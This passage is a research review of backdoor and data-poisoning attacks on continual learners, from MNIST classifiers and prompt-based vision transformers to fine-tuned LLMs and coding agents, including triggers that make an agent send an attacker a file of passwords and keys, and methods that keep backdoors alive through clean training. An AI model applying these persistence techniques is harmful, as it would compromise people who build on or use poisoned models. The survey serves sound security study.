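Two problems make some of the digit results hard to interpret. First, the paper describes the trigger as a 4-by-4 square in the bottom right corner with pixel values of 0. That corner is already black in an ordinary MNIST image, so the square would change nothing and no network could respond to it. The reported success rates of about 90% on split MNIST make sense only if the experimenters had rescaled the pixels so that 0 no longer meant black, or if the trigger differed from the description. Second, the attack on DGR succeeded 91% of the time on permuted MNIST, but the network's clean accuracy was only 26% or 35%, depending on the architecture. A network that has forgotten most of what it learned may favour one label for reasons unrelated to the trigger. The colour results under LwF have neither problem.

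The latent attack shows that a backdoor can survive clean continual learning if someone places it carefully. This is a concern for anyone who downloads a partly trained model and continues its training. The attack does not show how long a backdoor lasts when the attacker supplies only some of the images, as in the 2023 study.

### Repeated updates without any protection

The expectation that backdoors fade goes back to *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022), which Guo and colleagues cite for it. Its models had no protection against forgetting and received ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on new data, each time the data had drifted a little.

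Li and colleagues trained an initial model on half of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They used the other half for 15 updates, rotating the MNIST digits by another 4 degrees each time or slightly shifting the colours of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The attacker could poison either the initial training data or the first update, usually 10% of the data, and all later data was clean. They measured persistence as the number of updates for which attack success stayed above 50%, up to a maximum of 14.

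Attack success declined gradually for all three triggers tested, on both datasets, while clean accuracy held steady. The difference arose because every update gave the model more training on the clean task, using fresh, correctly labelled digits or photographs of the same ten classes, and none on the trigger.

How quickly the backdoor faded depended on several conditions:

- **When the attacker struck.** Backdoors from the initial training usually outlasted those from a later update. Li and colleagues suggest that full training spreads the response more widely through the network.
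- **How visible the trigger was.** Larger or stronger triggers lasted longer, and the least visible of the three attacks, which slightly warps the image, faded fastest.
- **How much the data changed.** Bigger steps in rotation or colour shortened the backdoor's life.
- **The learning rate**, which sets the size of each training step. At 0.5 instead of the usual 0.01, no backdoor survived a single update, although clean accuracy after 15 updates also fell, to 91% on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10. A schedule that rose to 0.5 and came back down removed most backdoors just as fast and kept accuracy at 99% and 91%.

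Training for longer at the same rate made much less difference. Raising the number of passes per update from 5 to 20 made the backdoor disappear only slightly sooner, so the amount of clean training is a poor predictor of whether a backdoor survives.

Li and colleagues also offer a proof that clean training removes backdoors, for models whose loss is strongly convex, which means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Suppose a share α of the training data is poisoned. Let θ* be the best parameters for clean data and θ_mix the parameters that the poisoned training produces. Then

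‖θ_mix − θ*‖ ≤ α · ‖∇L_p(θ*)‖ / (α·σ_p + (1 − α)·σ_b),

where L_p is the loss on triggered images and σ_p and σ_b describe how steeply curved the poisoned and clean losses are. More poison can thus push the model further from θ*. Clean training then brings it back, with a remaining distance that shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps, provided the learning rate also falls at the right pace.

The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, so its conclusion follows largely from that assumption. A deep network has many sets of parameters that handle clean images equally well, and some of them contain a backdoor. Once clean training reaches one of those, nothing in the clean loss moves the parameters away from it. The proof also assumes that later data come from the original distribution, whereas the experiments let the distribution drift. One experimental result contradicts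 the theory. According to the bound, more poison should slow removal, but in the networks a higher poison rate made the backdoor last longer only up to a point. Beyond that, the backdoor lasted for less time and eventually did not persist at all. Li and colleagues do not explain this result.

### When fine-tuning fails to remove a backdoor

*Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) treats the attack and later clean training as two tasks in a sequence. In their account, fine-tuning removes a backdoor through catastrophic forgetting, so the attacker wants to prevent the forgetting that benefits the user of a poisoned model.

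Their baseline results show how unreliable this benefit is. They poisoned 10% of the training data, then fine-tuned the network for 50 passes over a small clean set. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of *BadNets* fell from 99.64% to 1.79% at a learning rate of 0.01, and to 14.08% at 0.005. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, fine-tuning disabled a backdoor at the higher learning rate but left it nearly intact at half that rate. The table gives attack success rates on GTSRB in per cent.

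| Trigger | Before fine-tuning | After, learning rate 0.005 | After, learning rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets*: small coloured square | 99.99 | 93.31 | 3.09 |
| Blended: second picture mixed into the image | 99.97 | 52.74 | 1.86 |
| SIG: wave-like stripes | 99.99 | 2.86 | 0.14 |
| Dynamic: computed for each image | 99.98 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

With the same network, data and learning rate, survival ranged from 0.15% to 93.31% depending on the trigger. Testing one trigger at one learning rate could therefore suggest that backdoors almost vanish or that they survive almost intact. Survival also depended on the architecture. On CIFAR-10 at the higher learning rate, 52.07% of the blended trigger's success survived in ResNet-20, a lighter network, compared with 9.73% in VGG-16.

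Pham and colleagues tested networks along the straight line from the poisoned network's parameters to the fine-tuned network's. Clean accuracy hardly changed along the way, while attack success fell towards zero. So there is a connected region of parameters that give about the same clean accuracy, and the backdoor works in only part of it. The bowl-shaped model leaves this out. Whether clean training removes the backdoor depends on how far and in which direction it moves the parameters, which would explain why the learning rate has such a strong effect.

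Pham and colleagues use this picture to design a more durable attack. The attacker first plants the backdoor, using an optimiser designed to find "flat" solutions, where the loss stays low even if the parameters shift somewhat. The attacker then continues training on clean data, in gentle steps and with a continual learning method that discourages forgetting. The resulting network has already kept its backdoor through something like the user's fine-tuning. This attack requires control of the entire training process, as in the original *BadNets* scenario.

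A side experiment by Pham and colleagues matters more for continual learners than their attack itself. It includes the comparison missing from the 2023 study, a network without protection against forgetting. Starting from the same backdoored network, they ran the second, clean stage on CIFAR-10 with and without that protection. Each cell gives attack success and clean accuracy after that stage, in per cent.

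| Learning rate in the clean stage | No protection | EWC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 / 91.64 | 100 / 91.89 |
| 0.005 | 100 / 91.23 | 100 / 91.27 |
| 0.01 | 7.07 / 89.76 | 82.09 / 85.32 |

At the two lower rates, the backdoor survived completely with or without EWC. At 0.01, clean training almost completely removed the backdoor from the network without EWC, but EWC's protection against forgetting preserved most of it in the other network. After another round of fine-tuning without EWC in either network, attack success was 6.34% in the network that had never used EWC and 79.91% in the one that had.

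This is the most direct evidence that a continual learning method can preserve a backdoor which clean training would otherwise remove. In the same case where EWC preserved the backdoor, it also lowered clean accuracy by more than four points. A strong penalty holds all the important parameters in place, including some that clean training would have improved.

The experiment only partly substitutes for a test on a real sequence of tasks, because the clean images belonged to the same ten classes as before and the search for flat solutions had already given the backdoor an advantage. The table also covers only one network and one type of trigger, and it does not report variation between runs. But the comparison between its two columns is fair, since the runs in both had the same starting point.

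Pham and colleagues also ran a test without the search for flat solutions, putting the network through the gentle clean stage and then ordinary fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, attack success afterwards was 23.19% if the gentle stage had used no protection, 40.52% with EWC and 50.91% with A-GEM, compared with 1.79% for a conventionally trained network. Even unprotected clean training, if gentle enough, seems to have made the backdoor harder to remove later. A continual learner that makes small updates might also make a backdoor harder to remove, without any help from an attacker.

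### A low success rate can hide a dormant backdoor

A backdoor may persist even when its attack success rate is low, although all these studies treat a falling rate as a sign that the backdoor is disappearing. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* applied existing repair methods to ResNet-18 networks with ten kinds of backdoor, then briefly retrained the repaired networks on data that included a few poisoned examples. For four of the methods, the average attack success rate was between 11% and 27% after the repair and between 51% and 78% after the retraining.

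The study reports that clean networks resisted the same retraining, which suggests that the few poisoned examples were not simply planting a new backdoor. It also tested an idealised repair, in which the defender has the real triggered images and trains the network to label them correctly. The attack's average success rate was 0.44% after that repair, and retraining raised it only to 10.04%. The much larger rebound after other repairs suggests that those networks still contained most of what they needed to recognise the trigger.

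These were deliberate repairs, not ordinary clean training, so the result does not prove that a backdoor which fades over a series of tasks remains dormant. It is a plausible guess, because retraining can also recover clean tasks that a network seems to have forgotten. This would matter for a continual learner because the attacker may get another chance to supply data, and a few images that are too weak to plant a backdoor might still reactivate one. Li and colleagues found that poisoning several updates generally made a backdoor last longer once the poisoning stopped, which is compatible with this possibility.

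The study's theory also helps explain why clean training removes backdoors unreliably. In its linear approximation, later training erases the backdoor completely only if it pushes the parameters back along the direction in which the backdoor moved them, without disturbing the directions that the clean task needs. Earlier work cited in the study found that these two sets of directions are nearly perpendicular for many attacks. In those cases, training on clean data should barely move the parameters along the backdoor's direction, so the backdoor should survive.

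That prediction matches the results at low learning rates but fails at high ones, where a few passes over clean images removed *BadNets* almost entirely. A possible reason is that the approximation treats each parameter's influence on the output as fixed, which is reasonable while the parameters stay close to their starting values. Large steps move them further away, which changes their influence, and clean training can then damage the backdoor as a side effect.

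### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict between the 2023 study by Zhong and colleagues and the work of Guo and colleagues may come from how they measured the attack's success. Zhong and colleagues measured accuracy on triggered images, so any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. Guo and colleagues counted only answers that matched the attacker's chosen label. A weakened backdoor that still causes errors but no longer produces that label would appear to persist by the first measure and to fade by the second.

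The tasks also differed. Zhong and colleagues got their clearest results in the domain-incremental setting, where the attacker's label remains a valid answer throughout. Guo and colleagues worked in the task-incremental setting, with two new classes in each task. If they tested the trigger on each new task's images, it had to affect outputs that did not exist when the attacker planted the backdoor.

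The amount of training probably contributed too. Guo and colleagues made 100 passes over 10,000 images per task in batches of 128, or about 7,800 updates per task and 31,000 after the poisoned one. Zhong and colleagues used settings from van de Ven and Tolias, which allow 2,000 updates per split MNIST task. But Li and colleagues found that extra passes matter less than the learning rate, so the number of updates is unlikely to explain the results by itself, and learning rates are hard to compare between networks that use different optimisers. The change from digits to colour photographs pushes the results in the same direction, since Zhong and colleagues found weaker backdoors on CIFAR.

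The difference in results may come from what each method protects. EWC holds parameters in place, so if the poisoned images influenced those parameters, it also preserves part of the backdoor. LwF protects only the network's outputs on the new task's images, none of which carry the trigger, so the network's response to the trigger can change without increasing the LwF loss. This would explain why the backdoor persisted strongly under EWC in 2023 and faded under LwF in 2025, and it suggests that no single answer holds for all continual learning methods.

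This cannot be the full explanation, because Zhong and colleagues also found LwF vulnerable on permuted MNIST. The obvious check would be to plant an ordinary *BadNets* backdoor in Task 1 of split CIFAR-10 and train the remaining tasks three times, with EWC, with LwF and with no protection. Experimenters would measure attack success on Task 1's images after every task and compare it with the figure for an unpoisoned network. Guo and colleagues ran the LwF part of this comparison. Pham and colleagues ran the EWC and unprotected parts, but with a single clean stage in place of new tasks.

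## Backdoors in pre-trained models that keep being trained

Early studies of these attacks used small networks that started untrained and learned everything, including the backdoor, from their own sequence of tasks. Many continual learners now start from a large model that another organisation has already trained on a huge collection of images or text. If the learner freezes this pre-trained model and trains only a few added parameters, poisoned data can influence only those parameters. But the attacker may also be the supplier of the pre-trained model, in which case the backdoor is in place before the learner's first task.

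### How prompt-based learners work

Prompt-based continual learning freezes the pre-trained model, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors. The learner trains prompts, which are short lists of extra vectors added to the sequence, and a classifier that turns the transformer's output into a label. Different prompts adapt the same frozen network to different tasks.

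The first method of this kind, Learning to Prompt (L2P), works as follows.

1. The frozen transformer processes the image x without prompts. Its output at the first position, q(x), serves as a summary of the image.
2. Every prompt in a shared pool has a learned key k_i. The learner selects the few prompts whose keys are most similar to q(x).
3. The transformer processes the image again with those prompts, and the classifier chooses a label.
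4. Training adjusts the prompts, the keys and the classifier to minimise

L = cross-entropy(prediction, y) − λ · Σ_i cos(q(x), k_i),

where the sum covers the selected keys. The second term pulls each key towards the images that select it.

The learner stores no old images, which suits a company that collects private data from several suppliers. These methods also work in the class-incremental setting, where EWC and similar methods fail even without an attack.

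### An attacker who supplies one class

In *Attack on Prompt*, Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2025) attacked six prompt-based learners. Their attacker supplies the training images for a single class and wants the learner to assign any image with the trigger, a faint added pattern, to that class. The attacker cannot see the model, the training procedure or the other suppliers' images. The attacker also cannot change labels, so this is a clean-label attack.

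Correct labels make the attack harder. If a stamped picture of a robin is labeled "robin", the network does not have to learn the stamp, because the bird alone is enough to predict the label. The attacker therefore has to compute a pattern that the model will learn anyway. Nguyen and colleagues set three requirements for this pattern.

The trigger must work on images from other suppliers. Nguyen and colleagues developed their trigger on a stand-in learner trained with public images. They reasoned that prompts determine how the transformer's features translate into labels, so a trigger that controls which prompts the learner selects should work whatever the image shows. In one of their tests, triggered images consistently best matched the prompt that clean images matched least.

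That result may also help explain why the backdoor lasts. The summary q(x) comes from the frozen transformer, so later training cannot change it. If clean images seldom select the prompt that the trigger selects, later clean training will seldom change that prompt. Something similar happens with EWC when a trigger uses pixels that are dark in every clean image. The backdoor in the prompts is still only partly protected, because later training changes the keys of other prompts and parts of the classifier.

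The second requirement is that the trigger keeps working as the model continues to learn. Nguyen and colleagues adjusted the trigger while their stand-in learner was training on new data, so that the trigger did not depend on one fixed state of the model. They compared it with Narcissus, an existing clean-label attack that also needs images from only one class. Narcissus did well on the first task, but after five tasks its success rate had fallen to between about 10% and 58%, depending on the learner and the public dataset, while the new trigger's stayed above 99.9%.

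Finally, the trigger must be more than adversarial noise. A pattern optimised to produce a certain label may produce it in any model, including one that never saw a poisoned image. That would be an evasion attack, and a high success rate would not be evidence of a backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues found this problem when they optimised the trigger with the usual loss function, which rewards raising the attacker's class far above all the others. Between 34% and 97% of triggered images fooled clean learners. With a loss that scores each class separately, the figure was 0.00% in all four tests. This check on unpoisoned models, which many earlier studies lack, makes the attack's success rates easier to trust.

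### Success over 5, 10 and 20 tasks

The experimenters ran their main tests on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renderings of 200 kinds of object, which they divided into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. The attacker's class belonged to the first task. The table gives attack success rates in per cent after the last task, averaged over images from all tasks.

| Learner | How it differs from L2P | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
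|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | – | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.2 |
| L2P-PGP | Restricts the direction of updates to limit forgetting | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.8 |
| DualPrompt | Has shared and task-specific prompts | 99.6 | 99.3 | 96.2 |
| DualPrompt-PGP | Combines the two changes above | 99.8 | 99.2 | 97.0 |
| HiDe-Prompt | Splits the learning problem into levels; used a different pre-trained model | 98.7 | 94.7 | 93.8 |
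| CODA-Prompt | Blends all prompts instead of selecting a few | 98.2 | 96.6 | 71.3 |

Clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the accuracy of unattacked learners. On CUB200, a dataset of images of 200 bird species split into five tasks, four of the learners gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of triggered images. Images that already belong to the attacker's class can hardly inflate these rates because there are so many classes, whereas they could inflate the rates more in the two-class tasks of earlier studies.

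The attacker poisoned 25 images, which Nguyen and colleagues report as 0.1% of the whole ImageNet-R dataset and 0.5% of the whole CUB200 dataset. In the ten-task sequence, 25 images are about 1% of the first task's data. They are also about a fifth of the attacker's class in ImageNet-R and most of it in CUB200, which has only about 30 training images per species. An attacker who supplies the whole class could do this, but anyone inspecting that class alone would find many altered images. With only five poisoned images, the attack still succeeded 92% of the time on L2P and 91% on L2P-PGP.

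Nguyen and colleagues also made the pattern three times as strong at test time as in the poisoned training images, where it changed each pixel by at most 16 of 255 grey levels. An attacker who needs the trigger to go unnoticed in use may not be able to strengthen it like this.

The attack succeeded less often with 20 tasks than with 5 for every learner, and much less often for CODA-Prompt. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the general decline to forgetting. Dilution of the poison cannot explain it, because 25 images make up a larger share of a task when the tasks are smaller. The researchers attribute CODA-Prompt's result to its blending of prompts, which lets prompts from clean data influence the answer even when the trigger is present. Blending did little to weaken the attack over five tasks, so its effect must depend on how much the learner has trained since the poisoning.

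These results are also relevant to the prediction by Zhong and colleagues that better learners would be more vulnerable. Across 20 tasks, CODA-Prompt and HiDe-Prompt had the highest clean accuracy, about 71%, and the lowest attack success rates. L2P had the lowest clean accuracy, 60.5%, and one of the highest attack success rates. However, the comparison is biased against L2P because the attacker's stand-in learner was a copy of it.

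The backdoor spread to earlier tasks as well as later ones. When the attacker's class arrived in the last of ten tasks, L2P assigned that class to 99.9% of triggered images from all ten. Under generative replay on permuted MNIST, a backdoor from the last task had spread only weakly to earlier ones. A shared, frozen transformer probably makes spread easier because it represents the trigger the same way in images from every task. However, the MNIST attack used an unoptimised checkerboard trigger, so pre-training is not the only difference between the two experiments.

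The backdoor can also be in the frozen model itself. *BadBone* (2026) describes a backdoor in the pre-trained image model that stays inactive until a learned prompt and the trigger appear together. Prompt training never changes the parameters that hold the backdoor.

### Replaying clean text can preserve a backdoor

Users often fine-tune all of a language model's parameters, then do so again for another task. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) studied, in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, an attacker who releases a poisoned model and has no influence on what happens to it afterwards. The backdoor made the model refuse to answer whenever a prompt about the sentiment of a film review (from the SST-2 dataset) ended with the trigger.

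The user then fine-tuned the model in two rounds, first on clean SST-2 data and then on two unrelated datasets, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short programming exercises (MBPP). Cui and colleagues ran the second round in three ways on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After the first round, the model's attack success rate was 100% and its SST-2 accuracy was 94.3%. The table gives the figures after the second round, in per cent.

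| Second round | Attack success | SST-2 accuracy | GSM8K accuracy | MBPP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters, no replay | 67 | 80.8 | 46 | 45.8 |
| All parameters, replay of clean SST-2 data | 100 | 87.8 | 41 | 46.2 |
| Some parameters frozen | 100 | 95.0 | 58.2 | 9.8 |

Without protection against forgetting, the model forgot part of the sentiment task and part of the backdoor. Replay reduced forgetting of the task and completely prevented forgetting of the backdoor. The replayed examples contained no triggers or false answers, so ordinary examples of the old task were enough to preserve the backdoor. In the replay described earlier, by contrast, stored or generated copies of the poison return to training.

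This is good evidence for the claim, first made about EWC, that a method that retains knowledge also retains a backdoor, because the runs started from the same poisoned model and differed in how they protected old knowledge. They also trained on new tasks, whereas Pham and colleagues compared training with and without EWC on clean images of the original classes. The frozen run preserved the backdoor but is less informative because it barely learned to program, scoring 9.8% on MBPP. Its backdoor may have survived partly because the model changed too little.

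The trigger matters as much as the replay. To make the backdoor last, Cui and colleagues optimised the trigger so that learning the backdoor and learning the clean task would require similar changes to the model. Replaying the clean task then protects both, whereas with other triggers it protected only the clean task. The table shows attack success for a trigger optimised only to make the initial backdoor strong. The second round included replay in every case.

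| Model | At release | After clean SST-2 data | After mathematics and programming, with replay | Final SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100 | 91 | 15 | 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4 | 17 | 94.9 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 100 | 77 | 29 | 93.8 |

The first and last rows are the most informative because the backdoor was still strong in those models when the second round began. It then mostly disappeared, even though replay kept accuracy on the old task above 91%. A plain trigger of rare words did even worse on Qwen2.5-1.5B, falling from 46% to zero in the first round. Replay may have slowed the decline of these backdoors, but Cui and colleagues did not publish a run without replay for comparison.

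So retaining a task also retains a backdoor attached to it when the two depend on the same features of the model, but not necessarily otherwise. This fits what EWC's formula implies about parameters that clean and triggered images share.

The lasting backdoor also made Qwen2.5-1.5B worse at GSM8K and SST-2. After both rounds with replay, the poisoned model scored 41% and 87.8% respectively, compared with 58.9% and 93.6% for a model without a backdoor. A user with a clean model for comparison would notice the difference. The two smaller models showed no such loss on these two tasks.

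### Why some backdoors resist clean training

A simple approximation describes what one step of clean training does to a backdoor. Let L_b be the loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's output as the target, so that a lower L_b means a stronger backdoor. Let G_b be its gradient, G_c the gradient of the clean loss and η the step size. Then

L_b(θ − ηG_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η · (G_b · G_c).

The clean step strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients have a positive dot product, meaning they point in similar directions, and weakens it if the dot product is negative.

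Cui and colleagues measured the similarity of the gradients on a scale from −1 to 1. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a plain trigger had a similarity of 0.20, and clean SST-2 training reduced its attack success from 100% to 70%. The optimised trigger had a similarity of 0.60, and its success stayed at 100%. The trigger with the higher similarity survived better, as expected, but the approximation does not explain why the plain trigger weakened, since even a similarity of 0.20 should have strengthened the backdoor. One reason may be that they measured gradients at the output of the model's last layer, while fine-tuning changes parameters throughout the model. Gradients also change during training. The paper's theoretical bound contains a term that grows with the square of the total change in the parameters, so even perfect similarity at the start guarantees little after a large update.

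*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gradients of the parameters themselves in models that write software. For ordinary backdoors in three models, the product of the clean-training and backdoor gradients was negative every time, so clean training initially worked against the backdoor. This agrees with the steep loss of backdoor effectiveness that followed.

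### Software agents after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by editing files and running commands. Developers often build one by training somebody else's model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate recorded solutions. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks, and training makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely.

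Zhan and colleagues followed a backdoor through both stages, with 3,000 updates of fine-tuning and 150 of reinforcement learning. The trigger was a code comment that made the model output a command to send the attacker a file of passwords and keys. The developer's data were clean and came from different programming tasks than the attacker's. Each ordinary backdoor started at 100% success. The table gives the percentage of 100 triggered inputs that still produced the command, for ordinary backdoors and for those the attacker had strengthened before releasing the model.

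| Model | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoors' effect, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of the rest. When Zhan and colleagues checked the models during reinforcement learning, none issued the command on the 100 matching inputs without a trigger.

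A second test placed the trigger at the earliest possible point in the interaction. During reinforcement learning, the success rate rose from 6% to 12% for the ordinary backdoor in the 30B model, and from 34% to 42% for the strengthened one in the 7B model. With only 100 inputs, changes of this size could easily be due to chance, and Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved whether the increases are reproducible.

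Reinforcement learning may have left the backdoor intact simply because it changed the models less. Its learning rate was a hundredth of that used for fine-tuning, and it had a twentieth as many updates. In image classifiers, the learning rate alone could decide whether a backdoor survived. But there is reason to expect survival at any learning rate because, as Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Malice in Agentland*, a reward for completing tasks never penalises a response to a trigger that does not occur in training. In their experiment, three passes of reinforcement learning raised an agent's success rate on clean customer-service tasks from 35% to 45% and left the backdoor's success rate at 99.6%.

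Boisvert and colleagues, however, disagree with Zhan and colleagues about supervised fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, their backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time in customer-service agents and 100% of the time in agents that browse the web. The clean data for the customer-service agents came mostly from a general collection, with only 70 examples from the tasks used in the test. This could explain why those backdoors survived, but not why the web agents' did, since their clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data. The two studies used different triggers, models and tasks, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

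Results varied within the newer study too. In an earlier version of the experiment, the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped, and ordinary backdoors still succeeded 40% of the time in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model after fine-tuning, compared with 20% and 8% in the later version. Cui and colleagues' method for choosing lasting triggers raised the 7B figure only from 40% to 52%, whereas backdoors persisted almost perfectly in their own tests.

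The 30B results call for particular caution because few developers would build on a model that performed so poorly. Planting the backdoor reduced the number of problems the model solved, out of a standard set of 300 software problems, from 101 to 20, and the developer's training did not restore its performance.

The experiment most relevant to continual learners may be a small one in the appendix. Zhan and colleagues kept fine-tuning the 7B model with the ordinary backdoor after the backdoor's success rate had fallen to 20%. Another 3,100 updates on the same examples reduced it only to 17%. From about that point, more training on the same examples left it at 16%, while 3,100 updates on new examples reduced it to 2%. A likely reason is that a model that already fits its training data gets only small corrections from it, so its parameters barely change. Continual learners receive new data by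 design, and this result suggests that an unprotected one would keep losing an ordinary backdoor. The evidence comes from only one model, and the new examples also differed in that they recorded failed attempts instead of successful ones.

Later training that plants a second backdoor can erase the first. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) found that this happened in about 56% of 115 experiments.

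### Backdoors from the original training data

An attacker who cannot supply a finished model may still be able to plant a backdoor by publishing text that ends up in a model's pre-training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how such backdoors change during further training on clean text. They resumed pre-training of the openly available 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, adding examples in which a trigger made the text switch from English to German. They then trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps.

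The backdoors faded slowly. In one test the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much clean training as the one before. Three backdoors that began with success rates near 100% faded at different rates depending on how the poison was spread through the training batches. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so an early measurement would have ranked them wrongly. Souly and colleagues also report that their pre-training backdoors did not survive the later stages that turn a pre-trained model into an assistant.

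A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found backdoors that survived further training. They trained models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then trained them further in three clean stages: supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent run a program of the attacker's choice. In the model with 4 billion parameters, when the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, the attack's success rate after the three stages was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% respectively. When the trigger was a string of rare symbols, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Boisvert and colleagues had seen a similar gap when planting backdoors by fine-tuning. At a 5% poison rate, the success rate was 98.2% for a trigger made of meaningful text and 8.4% for a random-looking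 one of the same length.

These percentages are not comparable with those of Zhan and colleagues, who gave the model one attempt per input. Hu and colleagues gave it 32 and counted a success if any of them produced the command. If p is the chance of success in one attempt and is the same for every input, a rate of 92.7% requires

1 − (1 − p)^32 = 0.927, and so p ≈ 8%.

If some inputs are more vulnerable than others, the average chance must be higher than that. For the rare symbols, the same calculation gives about 0.3%. The generous count is reasonable for an attacker who can try many times, but it makes a weak backdoor look strong.

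In these models, clean fine-tuning at first made the backdoor more effective. Attack success was low straight after pre-training because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Once clean examples had taught it the format, the association it had already learned from the poisoned text began to affect its behavior. A test before then would have found little sign of the backdoor.

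## Poisoning that causes forgetting without a trigger

Several attacks make a continual learner fail on an old task by lowering its accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the attacker does not need to add a trigger at test time. But the attacker cannot choose which inputs fail, and anyone who tests the old task on clean inputs can see the drop in accuracy.

### Mislabelled images from an old task

The simplest attack of this kind is label flipping. The attacker takes images from an old task, gives them wrong labels and adds them to a later task's training data. Umer and Polikar's attack on generative replay was almost the same, but it also added a faint frame to every mislabelled image. In label flipping, no frame separates the mislabelled images from ordinary ones, so their labels directly contradict what the network has learned.

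In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) tested label flipping on sequences of five tasks. They mislabelled images from Task 1 and mixed them into the training data for Tasks 4 and 5. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean Task 1 images under DGR, a generative replay method. It also includes results for PACOL, their attack that keeps the labels correct, when the attacker knows the model.

| Benchmark | No attack | Label flipping, 1% poison | Label flipping, 3% | PACOL, 1% | PACOL, 3% |
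|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 93.3 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 87.3 | 84.7 |
| Split MNIST | 87.1 | 22.9 | 8.9 | 71.9 | 68.0 |
| Split SVHN | 71.0 | 35.5 | 20.1 | 68.8 | 65.0 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 78.3 | 76.9 | 71.9 | 76.9 | 76.3 |

On split MNIST, the attacked network's 8.9% accuracy on task 1 means that it still separates 0s from 1s but usually swaps their labels. Reversing its answers would give 91.1% accuracy, which is higher than the unattacked network's. "Forgetting" does not quite describe this result, because a network that had lost everything it learned about this two-class task would score about 50%.

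It is surprising that a 1% poison rate overcomes replay, because correctly labelled imitations of Task 1 images still outweigh the flipped ones by about a hundred to one during Task 5. The poison may work because the flipped images are the only real Task 1 images in the later training data. If the generator's imitations look different enough from real images, the network can learn true labels for the imitations and false labels for real images. It would then misclassify the test images, which are all real. The unattacked network scored only 87.1% on this easy task, which suggests that the imitations were poor. The poison in Task 4 may also have corrupted the classifier that labelled the replayed images for Task 5. Liu and Ditzler did not test either explanation.

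Small amounts of poison harmed regularization methods less. On rotated MNIST, 1% of flipped labels lowered EWC's Task 1 accuracy only from 63.2% to 60.8%, although 5% lowered it to 33.0%. These learners forgot much of Task 1 even without an attack.

The rotated MNIST results also reveal a gap in the evidence for the invisible frame. With 1% of labels flipped, DGR's accuracy on Task 1 fell by almost half, while accuracy on Tasks 3 to 5 stayed above 94%. The main sign that Umer and Polikar's networks had retained Task 1 was their high accuracy on other rotations, which does not prove that they had. Ordinary label flipping could therefore have caused some of the damage attributed to the frame.

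### The same effect with correct labels

PACOL leaves every label correct because false labels are easy to spot. *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks* (Li and Ditzler, 2022) introduced the approach a year earlier. The same two researchers wrote both papers, though the first author's surname is spelled differently.

PACOL exploits the fact that training data affect a network only through the gradients they produce. Ignoring replay and penalties, one training step on data with flipped labels is

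θ′ = θ − η · ∇L(x_new, y_new) − η · ∇L(x_old, y_false).

The last term does the damage. PACOL looks for a small change r to the current task's images that produces nearly the same term with correct labels:

∇L(x_new + r, y_new) ≈ ∇L(x_old, y_false), with no pixel of r larger than ε.

If the two gradients match, training on a slightly altered 8 labelled "8" changes the parameters in the same way as training on a 0 labelled "1".

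1. Calculate the gradient that mislabelled Task 1 images would produce.
2. Adjust the pixels of some current images over 40 small steps to bring their gradient closer to it.
3. Train a copy of the model on the altered images, then return to the first step. Against DGR, Liu and Ditzler ran this loop 15 times so that the poison would work at several stages of training.

PACOL did much less damage than label flipping. Its clearest success was on split MNIST, where 1% poison lowered Task 1 accuracy by 15 points. On CIFAR-10, the drop in accuracy was about as large as the measurement uncertainty. One reason may be that changing each pixel by at most 16 of 255 grey levels can produce only a limited range of gradients. PACOL also matches gradients at only a few points on the path the parameters take during training.

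Knowing the model hardly helped the attacker. On split MNIST with 1% poison, accuracy was 71.9% when the attacker knew the parameters, 71.2% when they knew only the architecture and 72.5% when they knew neither. But all three attackers needed images from Task 1.

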